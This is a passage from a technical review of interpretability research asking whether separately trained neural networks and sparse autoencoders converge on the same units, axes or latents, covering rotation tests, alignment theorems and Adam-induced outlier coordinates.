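Brown and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about image networks. They started from a theoretical argument that the randomness of a network's starting weights averages out as the network becomes infinitely wide, so two trained networks should differ only in the order of their units. To test whether networks of a practical size come near this limit, they trained pairs of ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and data orders, at widths from the standard up to 32 times as wide. They paired the units one to one and averaged the matching score over all layers. The average hardly changed with width and remained far from 1.

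This was surprising because other experiments had suggested that wide networks do become alike. In those experiments, researchers reorder the units of one network to match another with weights θ₁, and call the reordered weights θ₂. They then build new networks with the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

for values of α between 0 and 1. If the two networks use very different units, blending their weights should ruin both. For wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, however, the error rose by less than 2 per cent along the way. One might conclude that the networks were nearly the same once their units were in the right order.

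Brown and colleagues found evidence that much of the success of blending seems to come from wide networks' tolerance of disturbance rather than from matching units. The rise in error shrank with width even when they didn't reorder the units, and averaging a trained network's weights with random ones did less harm in wider networks.

Brown and colleagues also compared trained networks with untrained ones. At every width except the narrowest, two networks with random weights had a higher matching score than two trained networks. They take this as evidence against the view that training leads networks to the same units.

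Both results can hold, because the two teams compared trained networks with different things. Suppose that the matching scores were as follows (these numbers are invented):

| | Native axes | One network rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Two untrained networks | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Two trained networks | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Brown and colleagues' comparison corresponds to the native-axes column, where training lowers the score from 0.60 to 0.45. Khosla and Williams' comparison corresponds to the trained-network row, where rotation lowers the score from 0.45 to 0.30. In this example, training makes the units less alike overall but creates a preference for particular axes.

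Random networks probably match so well because a random layer does little more than mix its inputs, so many of its units follow the few properties that vary most from picture to picture, such as brightness. Any two such units will correlate, even if they belong to different networks. Training makes units' responses more specialised, which leaves more room for two networks to differ.

The rotated copy is the better baseline for testing whether networks share axes, because an untrained network differs from a trained one in much more than its axes. But Brown and colleagues' result still limits the conclusion, because if training led every network to the same set of units, trained pairs would score near 1 and no untrained pair could beat them. Image networks share a tendency towards certain axes, but each training run ends with its own set of units.

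### Twelve language models

There is less reason to expect the native axes of a language model's residual stream to be special, because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one at a time. De Varda and colleagues tested the residual streams of 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of LLaMA-3.2, and one model each from Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. The largest had about 3 billion parameters. Mamba isn't a transformer, so any pattern that also appears in Mamba can't depend on attention.

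Each model read the same 627 English sentences. De Varda and colleagues averaged each unit's activations over the words of each sentence, so every unit had a response profile of 627 numbers. They used the 160-million-parameter Pythia model as the reference and compared it with the other models and with a twin of the same architecture and size but a different training seed. For each pair, they applied the rotation test at four depths, rotating each model in turn while keeping the other fixed, and averaged the two results.

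The average correlation between matched units was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The average gap was 0.021, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027, and it ranged only from 0.020 to 0.022 across depths. The correlation fell as the rotation increased in all 12 pairs.

The twin had the highest native score, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it lowered the other scores. So the network with the same architecture and size agreed more overall, but not noticeably more on the axes. Whatever favours certain axes in these models seems to affect different architectures to a similar degree.

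With the best rotation de Varda and colleagues could find, every pair of models scored far higher than on its native axes. Most of what the models share therefore lies along directions other than those axes.

De Varda and colleagues found the same order of scores when they replaced the second model with other targets, including fMRI data from the brain's language areas, recorded while people read the same sentences in two experiments. Rotation lowered the average correlation between voxels and their best-matched units from 0.065 to 0.054 in the first experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the second, and all 12 models showed the drop in both. The correlations are low partly because the measurements are noisy. Even among the more reliable voxels that the researchers selected, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.09 in the first experiment and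 0.13 in the second. In the second experiment, though, the advantage of the native axes became marginal when the researchers required matched pairs to correlate positively, mainly because of the largest GPT-2 model.

They also matched single units with properties that people can name. Some tests checked whether a unit could distinguish well-formed examples from badly formed ones, such as a correct and an incorrect ending on an invented word, a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems". Others used people's ratings of 13,372 words on qualities such as how pleasant their meaning is or how strongly it involves sight or smell.

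| Property | Average advantage of native over rotated axes | Models with an advantage | Score after the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Category membership | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The best-rotation scores in the table come from fitting a separate rotation to each property. De Varda and colleagues also fitted a single rotation to all 16 feature tasks at once (12 of them make up the grammar test), and its scores differed from those in the table by at most about 0.015. So each model has a single set of perpendicular axes that suits all these properties far better than its native axes do, but training didn't line up the model's units with those axes.

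De Varda and colleagues fitted regressions that predict each property from all the units together. In every model, the weights were concentrated on fewer units with the native axes than after random rotation. This shows that the native basis is privileged within each model, but it isn't evidence of convergence between models, because two models could both concentrate the information in a few units and still divide it among those units differently.

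### How the gap grows during training

If the architecture alone created the preference for certain axes, that preference should exist before training begins. De Varda and colleagues tested this using 29 training snapshots of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At each snapshot, they compared two models of the same size that differed in seed and training data order.

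Before training, the gap between native and rotated scores averaged 0.003 (confidence interval −0.001 to 0.007). By the end of training it averaged 0.014 (0.010 to 0.018), with increases at all five model sizes. The largest increase came after about 30,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and the gap was still growing at the last snapshot. The architecture may contribute a little to the preference, but the models learn most of it during training.

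In all but the smallest size, both the native and the rotated matching scores peaked within the first 2,000 steps or so, then dropped and only partly recovered. In the two largest sizes, the overall geometry (the pattern of distances between sentences) became more alike throughout training. The advantage of native over rotated axes slowly increased after the first few thousand steps, although someone who looked only at the native scores could conclude that the models' units became less alike over that period. The apparent conflict between Brown and colleagues and Khosla and Williams could arise in the same way.

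### What "partially canonical" means

De Varda and colleagues call the native axes partially canonical because their score lies between that of random axes and the optimum, which fully canonical axes would reach.

When de Varda and colleagues included all voxels in the brain's language areas, native axes scored about a third of the way from random axes to the best rotation. In one experiment, the scores were 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The other experiment gives a similar fraction. De Varda and colleagues describe the shortfall as larger for other models and for nameable properties.

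We can infer little about the size of the gap from its consistency between models. If the native axes were arbitrary and each pair were independently as likely to show a positive gap as a negative one, all 12 gaps would have the same sign about once in 2,000 trials. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the pairs aren't fully independent. They all include the same Pythia model, so an oddity of that model could affect every comparison. The five pairs in the training experiment provide a partial check, because four of them involve models of other sizes and they also show the gap at the end of training.

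But the effect is small. Squaring a correlation gives the share of one unit's variation that another can account for, which is about 7 per cent for a correlation of 0.27 and about 6 per cent for 0.25. So when a single axis in one model is used to predict a unit in another, a native axis accounts for about one percentage point more of the unit's variation than a random axis does.

An average also doesn't show how the agreement is distributed. Every unit might match slightly better than a random axis would, or most units might be arbitrary while a few have close counterparts. If 3 per cent of the units had matches of 0.95 instead of 0.25 and the rest gained nothing, the average gap would be 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.021, the observed figure. Gurnee and colleagues' results show that such an uneven pattern is possible, at least for neurons inside the transformer's blocks. The difference matters to someone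 studying individual units, because in the uneven case only a few would be worth comparing across models.

The gap to the optimum is much smaller in the image and sound networks that Khosla and colleagues studied. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require a model to reuse the same units for many purposes, from word endings to the topic of a conversation, which would make it harder to give each property its own axis, but they regard this as an open question. The weaker effect in language models could also come from the kind of layer rather than from language. In the image networks that researchers usually test, a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, but it doesn't in the residual stream.

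### Neurons with one main role

In late 2026 two groups defended the study of individual neurons on other grounds, challenging the common view that neurons typically mix unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata (October 2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable on their own. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic (November 2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

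These claims are about what a neuron represents, not whether it would reappear in another training run. Suppose one network has a unit for cats and a unit for dogs, and another has a unit for young animals and a unit for adult ones. Each unit has a single, easily described role, but none has a good match in the other network. Conversely, if every training run produced a neuron that responded to the same mixture of citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean, that neuron would recur without having one main role.

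Counting positive and negative activations separately widens the difference. A neuron might represent one thing when it is positive and something unrelated when it is negative, and Cammarata would count both roles as clean. But if another network has a separate neuron for each role, neither will correlate perfectly with the original. Cammarata's estimate covers only one model, so it can't show how often this happens.

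De Varda and colleagues see their results as complementary support for studying native units. However, they tested the residual stream, while much of the recent work on neurons is about the layers inside each transformer block.

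## What in a network's architecture, task or training could fix its axes?

The clearest reason a network's own axes would differ from rotated ones is a nonlinearity that acts on each unit separately. Researchers have also proposed the demands of the task and the training algorithm as causes.

### Rotating two ReLU units

ReLU is the nonlinearity that sets negative values to zero. Take two ReLU units with values z₁ and z₂ before the ReLU. Rotating by 45 degrees at this point changes the values to (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Here are the results for three inputs:

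| Original values | Original outputs | Rotated values | Rotated outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 3 | 0, 3 | −2.83, 1.41 | 0, 1.41 |
| 0, 3 | 0, 3 | −2.12, 2.12 | 0, 2.12 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 3 | −1.41, 2.83 | 0, 2.83 |

In the crop network, the next layer could undo any rotation because nothing came between the rotation and that layer. Here, the next layer would have to recover the original outputs from the rotated ones with an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset). The three rotated outputs are equally spaced along a line, and any affine map would keep them equally spaced. But the first original unit's outputs are 0, 0 and 1, which are not equally spaced, so no affine map can recover them.

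For other inputs, even a more flexible map would fail. Without the rotation, the values (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) give the outputs (0, 1) and (0, 0). After the rotation, both give (0, 0), so the difference is lost. Reordering the units or multiplying one by a positive number is still harmless, because the next layer can compensate.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) tested whether the nonlinearity determines where activations cluster, using new activation functions whose special directions differed from the units' axes. The activations clustered only around the new directions. A follow-up, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), attributes the formation of roughly discrete clusters to functions that don't treat all directions alike. So in these networks the activation function made the units' axes special, but that doesn't explain why two networks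 would put the same property on an axis.

### When agreement up to an affine map forces agreement on axes

Yamins and Nayebi prove in *Contravariance Theory* that the nonlinearity can force two networks to share axes. They compare the values that networks A and B produce before the nonlinearity. A layer is weakly aligned if an affine map turns A's values into B's on every task input without merging any two points. It is strongly aligned if each unit of A has its own counterpart in B, equal to it up to scale.

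They call an axis "used" if its nonlinearity matters for the task. For ReLU, this means that the unit's pre-activation is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and that the next layer gives the unit a nonzero weight. A unit whose pre-activation is always positive doesn't count, because its ReLU returns every value unchanged. The units must also switch on and off at different places, so that duplicates count only once.

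The theorem is that if A and B are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used axis of A in the earlier layer matches a different axis of B. The proof for ReLU follows the bends in the function from one layer to the next:

1. The function is straight except where a used unit crosses zero, where it bends.
2. An affine map can stretch or tilt the function, but it can't create a bend or, if it merges no points, remove one.
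3. Affine maps relate the two networks both before and after the nonlinearity, so their bends must be in the same places.
4. Each bend marks the points where one unit is zero. Two affine functions that are zero at exactly the same points differ only by a constant factor, so the corresponding units match up to scale.

The 45-degree example fails at the third step because rotating the units moves the bends in the function from the two axes to the diagonals.

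Let m be the smallest number of used axes with which a network of the given architecture can reach a given loss on the task, and let d be the number of units in A's layer. Then the share of A's axes with an exact match satisfies

AxisAlign(A, B) ≥ m/d

If a layer has 100 units and the task requires a network to use at least 60 axes, at least 60 per cent of the axes must match. A network that uses 80 would have at least 80 matches, but the other 20 axes could point anywhere. For an easy task that requires only 5, the guarantee falls to 5 per cent. Yamins and Nayebi therefore treat m, the number of axes the task requires, as a measure of how hard the task is.

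Weak alignment is almost never exact in trained networks. A second version of the theorem allows for errors and guarantees approximate matches, with a penalty that grows with the square of the mismatch. The penalty also depends on a constant that Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated for standard architectures, so the theorem can't yet be used to predict how well the units of two particular networks should match.

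### From the last layer to earlier ones

The first theorem assumes that adjacent layers are already weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi explain how this could come about with a second result, which they call zippering. If two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, and every layer before it is minimal, meaning that it has no redundant units, then alignment passes backwards one layer at a time:

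1. Suppose the networks agree at one layer up to an affine map.
2. Each network computes its values there as a constant plus a weighted sum of nonlinear functions, one for each unit of the layer before.
3. If there are no redundant units, almost always only one set of functions can produce that sum, apart from changes such as reordering.
4. The units of the earlier layer must therefore match, and the argument starts again from there.

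"Almost always" means the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible weights. Training doesn't pick weights evenly from that space, so it could in principle favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this, but they leave the question open.

Small errors can grow on the way back. With an error e at the last layer, s, the share of axes in layer r that match to an accuracy of at least θ (where 1 is exact) is at least

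1 − e² × (L² for each step back) / ((1 − θ)² × d)

where L limits how much the error can grow in a step. This holds only if e is small enough. To see how quickly the guarantee can weaken, suppose that a layer has 100 units, θ is 0.9, e is 0.01 and L is 2. Five layers back, at least 1 − 0.0001 × 4⁵, or about 90 per cent, of the axes must match. Seven layers back, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

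Weak alignment at the last layer also requires more than equal accuracy, because two classifiers can each label 92 per cent of pictures correctly but mislabel different ones.

Some evidence suggests that networks approach weak alignment. Yamins and Nayebi cite measurements by Thobani and colleagues showing that linear maps between AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds worked well before the nonlinearity at each layer but much less well after it. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the nonlinearity makes the networks less similar, and the next linear step makes them more similar again by discarding differences that don't matter for the task. But the same pattern limits how many axes can match, because if every unit had an exact counterpart with the same sign, the networks would agree as closely after the ReLU as before it.

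### Spare units and easy tasks

Both theorems are most informative about networks with few spare units. Modern networks have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, but Yamins and Nayebi argue that the relevant comparison is between m and the number of units in a layer. A network could have many redundant weights and still use most of its axes. They point out that larger language models keep improving when data and computing power grow with them, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. They propose measuring m by narrowing layers or removing units until performance drops.

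Good performance alone doesn't rule out redundancy. For example, we can add two identical units with opposite outgoing weights to a network without changing its output. Their contributions cancel, whatever the units respond to. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes a related experiment. The researchers trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, starting from small weights, and treated these networks as minimal. They then used four kinds of transformation to build larger networks that computed exactly the same function with different internal representations. With almost no noise in the inputs or weights, the transformations didn't increase the test error. Because the researchers built the larger networks deliberately, the experiment doesn't show how much redundancy ordinary training produces.

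When Brown and colleagues made ResNet20 up to 32 times as wide, the matching score hardly changed. If the task required the same number of axes at every width, the guaranteed share m/d would have fallen to a thirty-second of its original value in the widest network. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because m/d is only a minimum, but something else seems to have determined the average agreement.

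In transformers, Yamins and Nayebi's theory covers the neurons inside each block and the attention heads. It matches each head only as a whole, because the coordinates within a head can still change. But few of the GPT-2 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied had close counterparts in other models. Perhaps those models were too far from weak alignment, or many of their neurons were redundant. Also, Yamins and Nayebi's main theorems are for ReLU and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, whereas GPT-2 uses GELU, though they expect the argument to extend to it.

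The theory doesn't cover the coordinates of the residual stream. Yamins and Nayebi's counterexample relies on the fact, described earlier, that changing the basis of an idealised network's whole stream needn't change its output. If an invertible matrix R relates the streams of two such networks, the streams are weakly aligned, and the alignment is exact. But for almost any R, each coordinate of one stream mixes all the coordinates of the other, so none match. Both networks solve any task equally well, so the task's difficulty can't fix the coordinates in this way. Yamins and Nayebi think this explains why Kapoor and colleagues found no special axes in vision transformers, since tests on the residual stream would miss special axes elsewhere in the blocks.

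### Experiments that change the axes

Brown and colleagues rotated and froze the layers of an image classifier, applying the rotations before the nonlinearity, as in the example with two ReLU units. Retraining the later layers could not recover the lost accuracy. Rotating and freezing a single layer also raised the error considerably, and raised it more in deeper layers.

This shows that features learned for one set of axes work badly after a random rotation, but not that the network had to learn those features. Brown and colleagues froze the rotated layer. If they had let it train, it could have changed its weights to undo the rotation.

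They found that later units match better when networks share frozen blocks, which shows how much later axes depend on earlier ones. This held for ConvNeXt, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. When they fed the output of one ConvNeXt network's early layers into another's later layers without adjusting it, there were fewer errors if the two networks shared the frozen blocks.

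Both architectures have residual connections, which carry the coordinates of early layers forward. Brown and colleagues considered whether these connections could tie every layer to the coordinates of the input. But image networks can perform well even with random early layers, so the early coordinates may differ between training runs. Freezing the blocks removes this variation by giving every network the same early coordinates, however arbitrary.

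Srivastava and colleagues, by contrast, let the axes change throughout training. They trained 100 AlexNets and 80 MyrtleCNNs, which are smaller convolutional networks, for 20 passes through the data each. The networks rewarded for resembling a reference network were more accurate than those penalised for it, and at every layer a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times.

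The lower accuracy of the penalised networks suggests that good sets of axes resemble one another, because if many equally good sets had little in common, avoiding one should barely lower accuracy. However, as noted earlier, the penalty may also have removed useful information. The reported tests compare a reward with a penalty, not with ordinary training, so they can't separate the benefit of matching the reference from the harm of avoiding it. Training also lasted only 20 passes, so the penalised networks may have been learning more slowly rather than heading for lower final accuracy.

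### How the optimizer can favour coordinates

Some coordinates of the residual stream are special, though neither the nonlinearity nor the task explains why. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as those of any other. In a 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in a typical layer. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature would usually spread over many coordinates instead of concentrating in a few.

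They measured this concentration with kurtosis, computed across the coordinates xᵢ of one activation vector with mean μ:

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

Numbers that follow a bell curve have a kurtosis of 3. If 999 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last coordinate is 30, the kurtosis is about 225. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues also found a kurtosis of about 3 after rotating their model's activations.

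The researchers then looked for the cause of the outliers. Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation vector, usually has a separate learned factor for each coordinate. They replaced these with a single factor, but the outliers remained. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers that read from or wrote to it. When all the layers shared the same rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream and appeared in the coordinates the layers used for their computations. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished. Both models performed essentially as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need these special coordinates. By elimination, the researchers suspected Adam, the optimizer that adjusted the weights.

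For each weight i, Adam keeps a running average of its gradient, which shows how the loss changes with that weight, and another of the squared gradient. The step is

stepᵢ = −η × (average gradient)ᵢ / (√(average squared gradient)ᵢ + ε)

where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Suppose two weights have gradients 3 and 4. Ordinary gradient descent moves them in the proportion 3 to 4. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so both weights move by the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves only along the first new axis. In the original coordinates this is the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is not the direction it took before. Gradient descent takes the same direction in both cases.

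Singh shows that reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't change Adam's path, but rotating them does, and tests this on pairs of transformers that initially compute the same function and differ only by rotations inside their attention heads. Under gradient descent, the two transformers in each pair stay together apart from tiny numerical errors, but under Adam they separate at the first step. By the end of training, the products of weight matrices that determine their attention scores differ by 56 per cent.

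### Tests of the Adam explanation

Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, ran the most direct test. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, a method that doesn't favour any axes. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was more than 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. Both models reached the same loss, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, so worse training can't explain the missing outliers.

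In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2 models. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. RMSProp, like Adam, scales each weight's step separately. The SGD model also predicted text worst, so this comparison alone is less conclusive. But they then developed OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before computing its averages. It removed the outliers without making the model worse.

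Weakening Adam's separate scaling of each weight has a similar effect. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that raising ε, a constant in the denominator of Adam's update, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ reduced the growth of kurtosis in a 130-million-parameter model. When ε is much larger than the typical gradient, Adam divides every weight's average gradient by roughly the same number. A lower learning rate also reduced the growth of kurtosis, as did SOAP, an optimizer that doesn't scale each weight separately in the original coordinates.

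Adam may not be the only cause. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) replaced Adam with Muon in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization*. Muon adjusts each weight matrix as a whole and, as Singh proves, respects rotations. They report that in 1.4-billion-parameter models, excess kurtosis fell from about 1,819 with Adam to 361 with Muon alone. To prevent the remaining outliers, they also replaced the separate normalisation factors with a single one and added a learned transformation of the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues had found that a single factor didn't help, but they were using Adam, which could have produced outliers by itself.

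There is also evidence that Adam works better in some coordinates than others. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Zhang, Maes and colleagues, 2025) found that Adam trained transformers less well after random rotations of the whole space of weights. Rotating each layer's weights separately did less harm, and rotating only among the weights leading into the same neuron preserved performance. This needn't conflict with the rotated models of Elhage and colleagues, which trained as well as the original. Those models changed the coordinates in which layers exchange information, without mixing the weights of different layers.

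*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) provides further evidence that the residual stream can work in many bases. Oskin inserted fixed rotations into the stream of a 12-layer language model, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached about the same quality. In another experiment, an extra loss term penalized correlations between the early layers' activations along randomly chosen axes. In seven of eight runs, the model trained successfully and adopted those axes. Its scores on two language tests stayed within the normal range, though its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.1 to 19.5.

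Ordinary training also left the choice of axes open. Oskin aligned two models that differed only in their seeds, using the directions from which they read out their predictions. The directions of their intermediate concepts were then about 90 degrees apart on average, no closer than random ones. The same measurement within a single model gave about 20 degrees. Both models were trained with a variant of Adam, so the optimizer's bias toward the coordinate axes wasn't enough to align their concepts. A rotation other than the one that aligns their read-outs might still match the two models' concepts.

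### Which causes could make separate runs agree

ReLU distinguishes the units' axes from rotated ones, but it treats every unit the same way, so it doesn't determine which property each unit represents. Adam also treats all coordinates alike, since reordering them only reorders its updates. Either can make the axes special within a run, but runs with different seeds will arrive at the same axes only if something they share also determines what the axes represent.

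The task and the data could fix a network's axes. If only a few sets of features solve a task well with the available units, and the nonlinearity favours giving each feature its own unit, independent runs should often end up with similar units. A preference for sparse activity could strengthen the effect, since Khosla and colleagues found that native axes need fewer active neurons than rotated ones. Runs that share early layers also agree, but only because they inherit the same choice of axes.

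De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam and the task may together fix the residual stream's axes. A layer's neurons write to the stream through output weights, and Adam scales each weight's updates separately. As a result, some coordinates might get most of their input from a few neurons. For example, if one neuron has a weight of 5 and the others have weights near 0.1, the coordinate may largely follow that one neuron. If the same neuron appears in another run and dominates a coordinate there, the two coordinates will match, even though no nonlinearity acts on them directly.

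The large outliers may contribute little to this agreement. Kaul and colleagues observed that the outliers appear in the same coordinates whatever the input, and suspect that they don't represent any meaningful feature. A large coordinate that doesn't vary raises the kurtosis but can't correlate with anything. High kurtosis in two models is therefore not evidence that their coordinates match.

One could test de Varda and colleagues' explanation by training pairs of models with Adam and with SGD until they reach the same loss, then applying the rotation test to both. If the small advantage of native coordinates in the residual stream requires Adam, it should disappear with SGD. The neurons inside the blocks could still match, because their nonlinearity would be the same.

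## Do sparse autoencoders trained twice on one model find the same directions?

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of one network receive the same activations, so any difference in the directions they find must come from the SAEs' own training.

### Latents shared between two seeds

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs on the output of the sixth feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. They gave each SAE 32,768 latents and trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the initial weights differed.

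To decide which latents the two SAEs shared, Paulo and Belrose compared both their decoder directions and their encoder vectors, the weights that determine what each latent responds to:

1. They found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine between decoder directions.
2. They found a second pairing in the same way, using encoder vectors.
3. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

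By this rule the SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on a feedforward layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 per cent.

Most latents in the Pythia SAEs had either a close counterpart or a poor one. Where the two pairings agreed on a partner, the average cosine was 0.72, and where they disagreed it was 0.33. Even 0.33 is about twice the best match expected among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions, so many of the poor matches may still be related. The shared fraction was essentially the same when Paulo and Belrose let every latent take its nearest neighbour instead of requiring each to have a different partner.

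Latents that recurred in more SAEs had better explanations on average, but some latents without a counterpart were also easy to interpret, such as one for country names in Supreme Court citations. A single SAE will therefore miss some interpretable features that an SAE trained with another seed would have learned.

### The same latents keep failing to recur

If two SAEs share 42 per cent of their latents, each latent might have a 42 per cent chance of appearing in any other SAE, or the same 42 per cent might always appear and the rest never. Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, which helps distinguish these cases. If each latent had a 58 per cent chance of being absent in each comparison, only 0.58⁸, or about 1 per cent, would be absent from all eight other SAEs. The actual figure was about 35 per cent, so some latents are far less likely to recur than others.

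The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as the number of seeds grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some latents would stay unmatched no matter how many SAEs were trained, though nine SAEs are too few to show where the curve ends up.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured more precisely how often each latent recurs, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, kept the 64 largest strengths and was trained on 1 billion tokens. Again, only the initial weights differed. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs.

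The reappearance rates had a large peak near 100 per cent and a smaller one near zero. In two sets of results for this layer and width, 45 and 52 per cent of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs), while 8 and 10 per cent were unstable (at most 5 per cent). That leaves between 38 and 47 per cent in the middle. For the overall average to be 75 per cent, these must reappear a little over 60 per cent of the time on average. Over a thousand of them had rates between 90 and 95 per cent, just below the cut-off for stability.

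### Which latents recur

Latents that are active more often tend to recur more often. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents were active on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. In Paulo and Belrose's nine SAEs, the most frequently active latents had counterparts in every other SAE and the least active had none. The relationship isn't strict, however, because a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than the typical matched one.

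Song and colleagues offer an explanation based on the SAE's limited number of latents. They generated artificial data from 800 known features in ten groups, some much more common than others, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents each group received was roughly proportional to its frequency raised to the power 1.34, so a group twice as common as another would get about 2.5 times as many. The rare groups received so few latents that the SAE recovered their features poorly.

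Stable and unstable latents also differ in content. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe what each latent responded to, and kept the descriptions that predicted its activity well. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of descriptions for unstable latents and 11 per cent for stable ones. "Phrase" appeared in 4 per cent for unstable latents and 32 per cent for stable ones. One unstable latent responded to words starting with "Tro", and one stable latent responded to "no longer" and similar negations. GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable latents with 88 per cent accuracy from the descriptions alone, in a test with 50 of each.

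### An average instead of a threshold

Song and colleagues first tested PW-MCC, their average of absolute cosines after one-to-one pairing, on artificial data, where they could also measure how well the SAEs recovered the true features. Each example combined three of 16 random directions in an eight-dimensional space. The average cosine between the learned and true directions was 0.97 for TopK SAEs with 16 latents and 0.63 for standard ReLU SAEs. By a rough calculation, two random sets of 16 directions in eight dimensions would score about 0.6, so the standard SAEs recovered very little. For both types, seeds agreed more when the SAEs recovered the true directions better.

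This relationship weakened when the number of latents didn't match the number of true features:

| Latents | True features | Recovery of true features | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With 160 latents, the SAE had a good match for nearly every true feature, but several latents could represent the same feature, and these latents varied between runs. The recovery score uses only the best 80 latents, while the agreement score also counts the spare ones. Two SAEs can therefore differ considerably even if both have found all the true features.

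Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on the residual stream at layer 8 of the language model Pythia-160M, using 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. Agreement between training runs was highest, at about 0.80, for TopK and the closely related BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents per batch rather than per token. The researchers chose the settings for each type that gave the highest agreement, so an SAE tuned for another purpose might score lower.

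For one pair of TopK SAEs, they reported that about 83 per cent of the paired latents had a cosine above 0.58 and 8 per cent had one below 0.34. The average cosine rose with frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest group of latents to 0.96 for the most common. Latents with similar directions also had similar descriptions. A language model rated the similarity of their descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 for the pairs with the highest cosines and 1.7 for those with the lowest.

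### Length of training and order of the data

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compared SAEs at different points in their training. Li trained TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M in eight runs, each with 16,384 latents and about 200 million activation vectors. Six runs differed in initial weights and data order, while the other two shared initial weights but used different data orders. Li counted a latent as matched if its absolute cosine similarity with at least one latent in the other SAE exceeded 0.9.

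Between the six seeds, the share of matched latents at layer 3 rose during training and reached 20 per cent at the end. For the two runs with the same initial weights, it fell to 30 per cent. These two SAEs were identical before training, so a different order of the same data was enough to move 70 per cent of their latents at least 26 degrees away from any counterpart. They still agreed more than SAEs with different initial weights, so the shared start had an effect, but the difference might shrink with longer training because one share was rising and the other falling.

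The amount of distinct data matters as well as the number of training steps. Li also trained SAEs on 12,288 activation vectors, repeating them until each SAE had processed about 33 million. The match rate between seeds was 0.004 per cent for SAEs with 16,384 latents and 0.3 per cent for SAEs with 2,048. With the full data, the narrower SAEs reached 31 per cent after half as much training as the wider ones.

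### Why 20, 30 and 75 per cent don't conflict

The main results came from different models, SAEs and matching rules:

| Study | Model and location | Latents | Training data | Matching rule | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, feedforward layer | about 131,000 | not stated | one-to-one, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 30% of latents |
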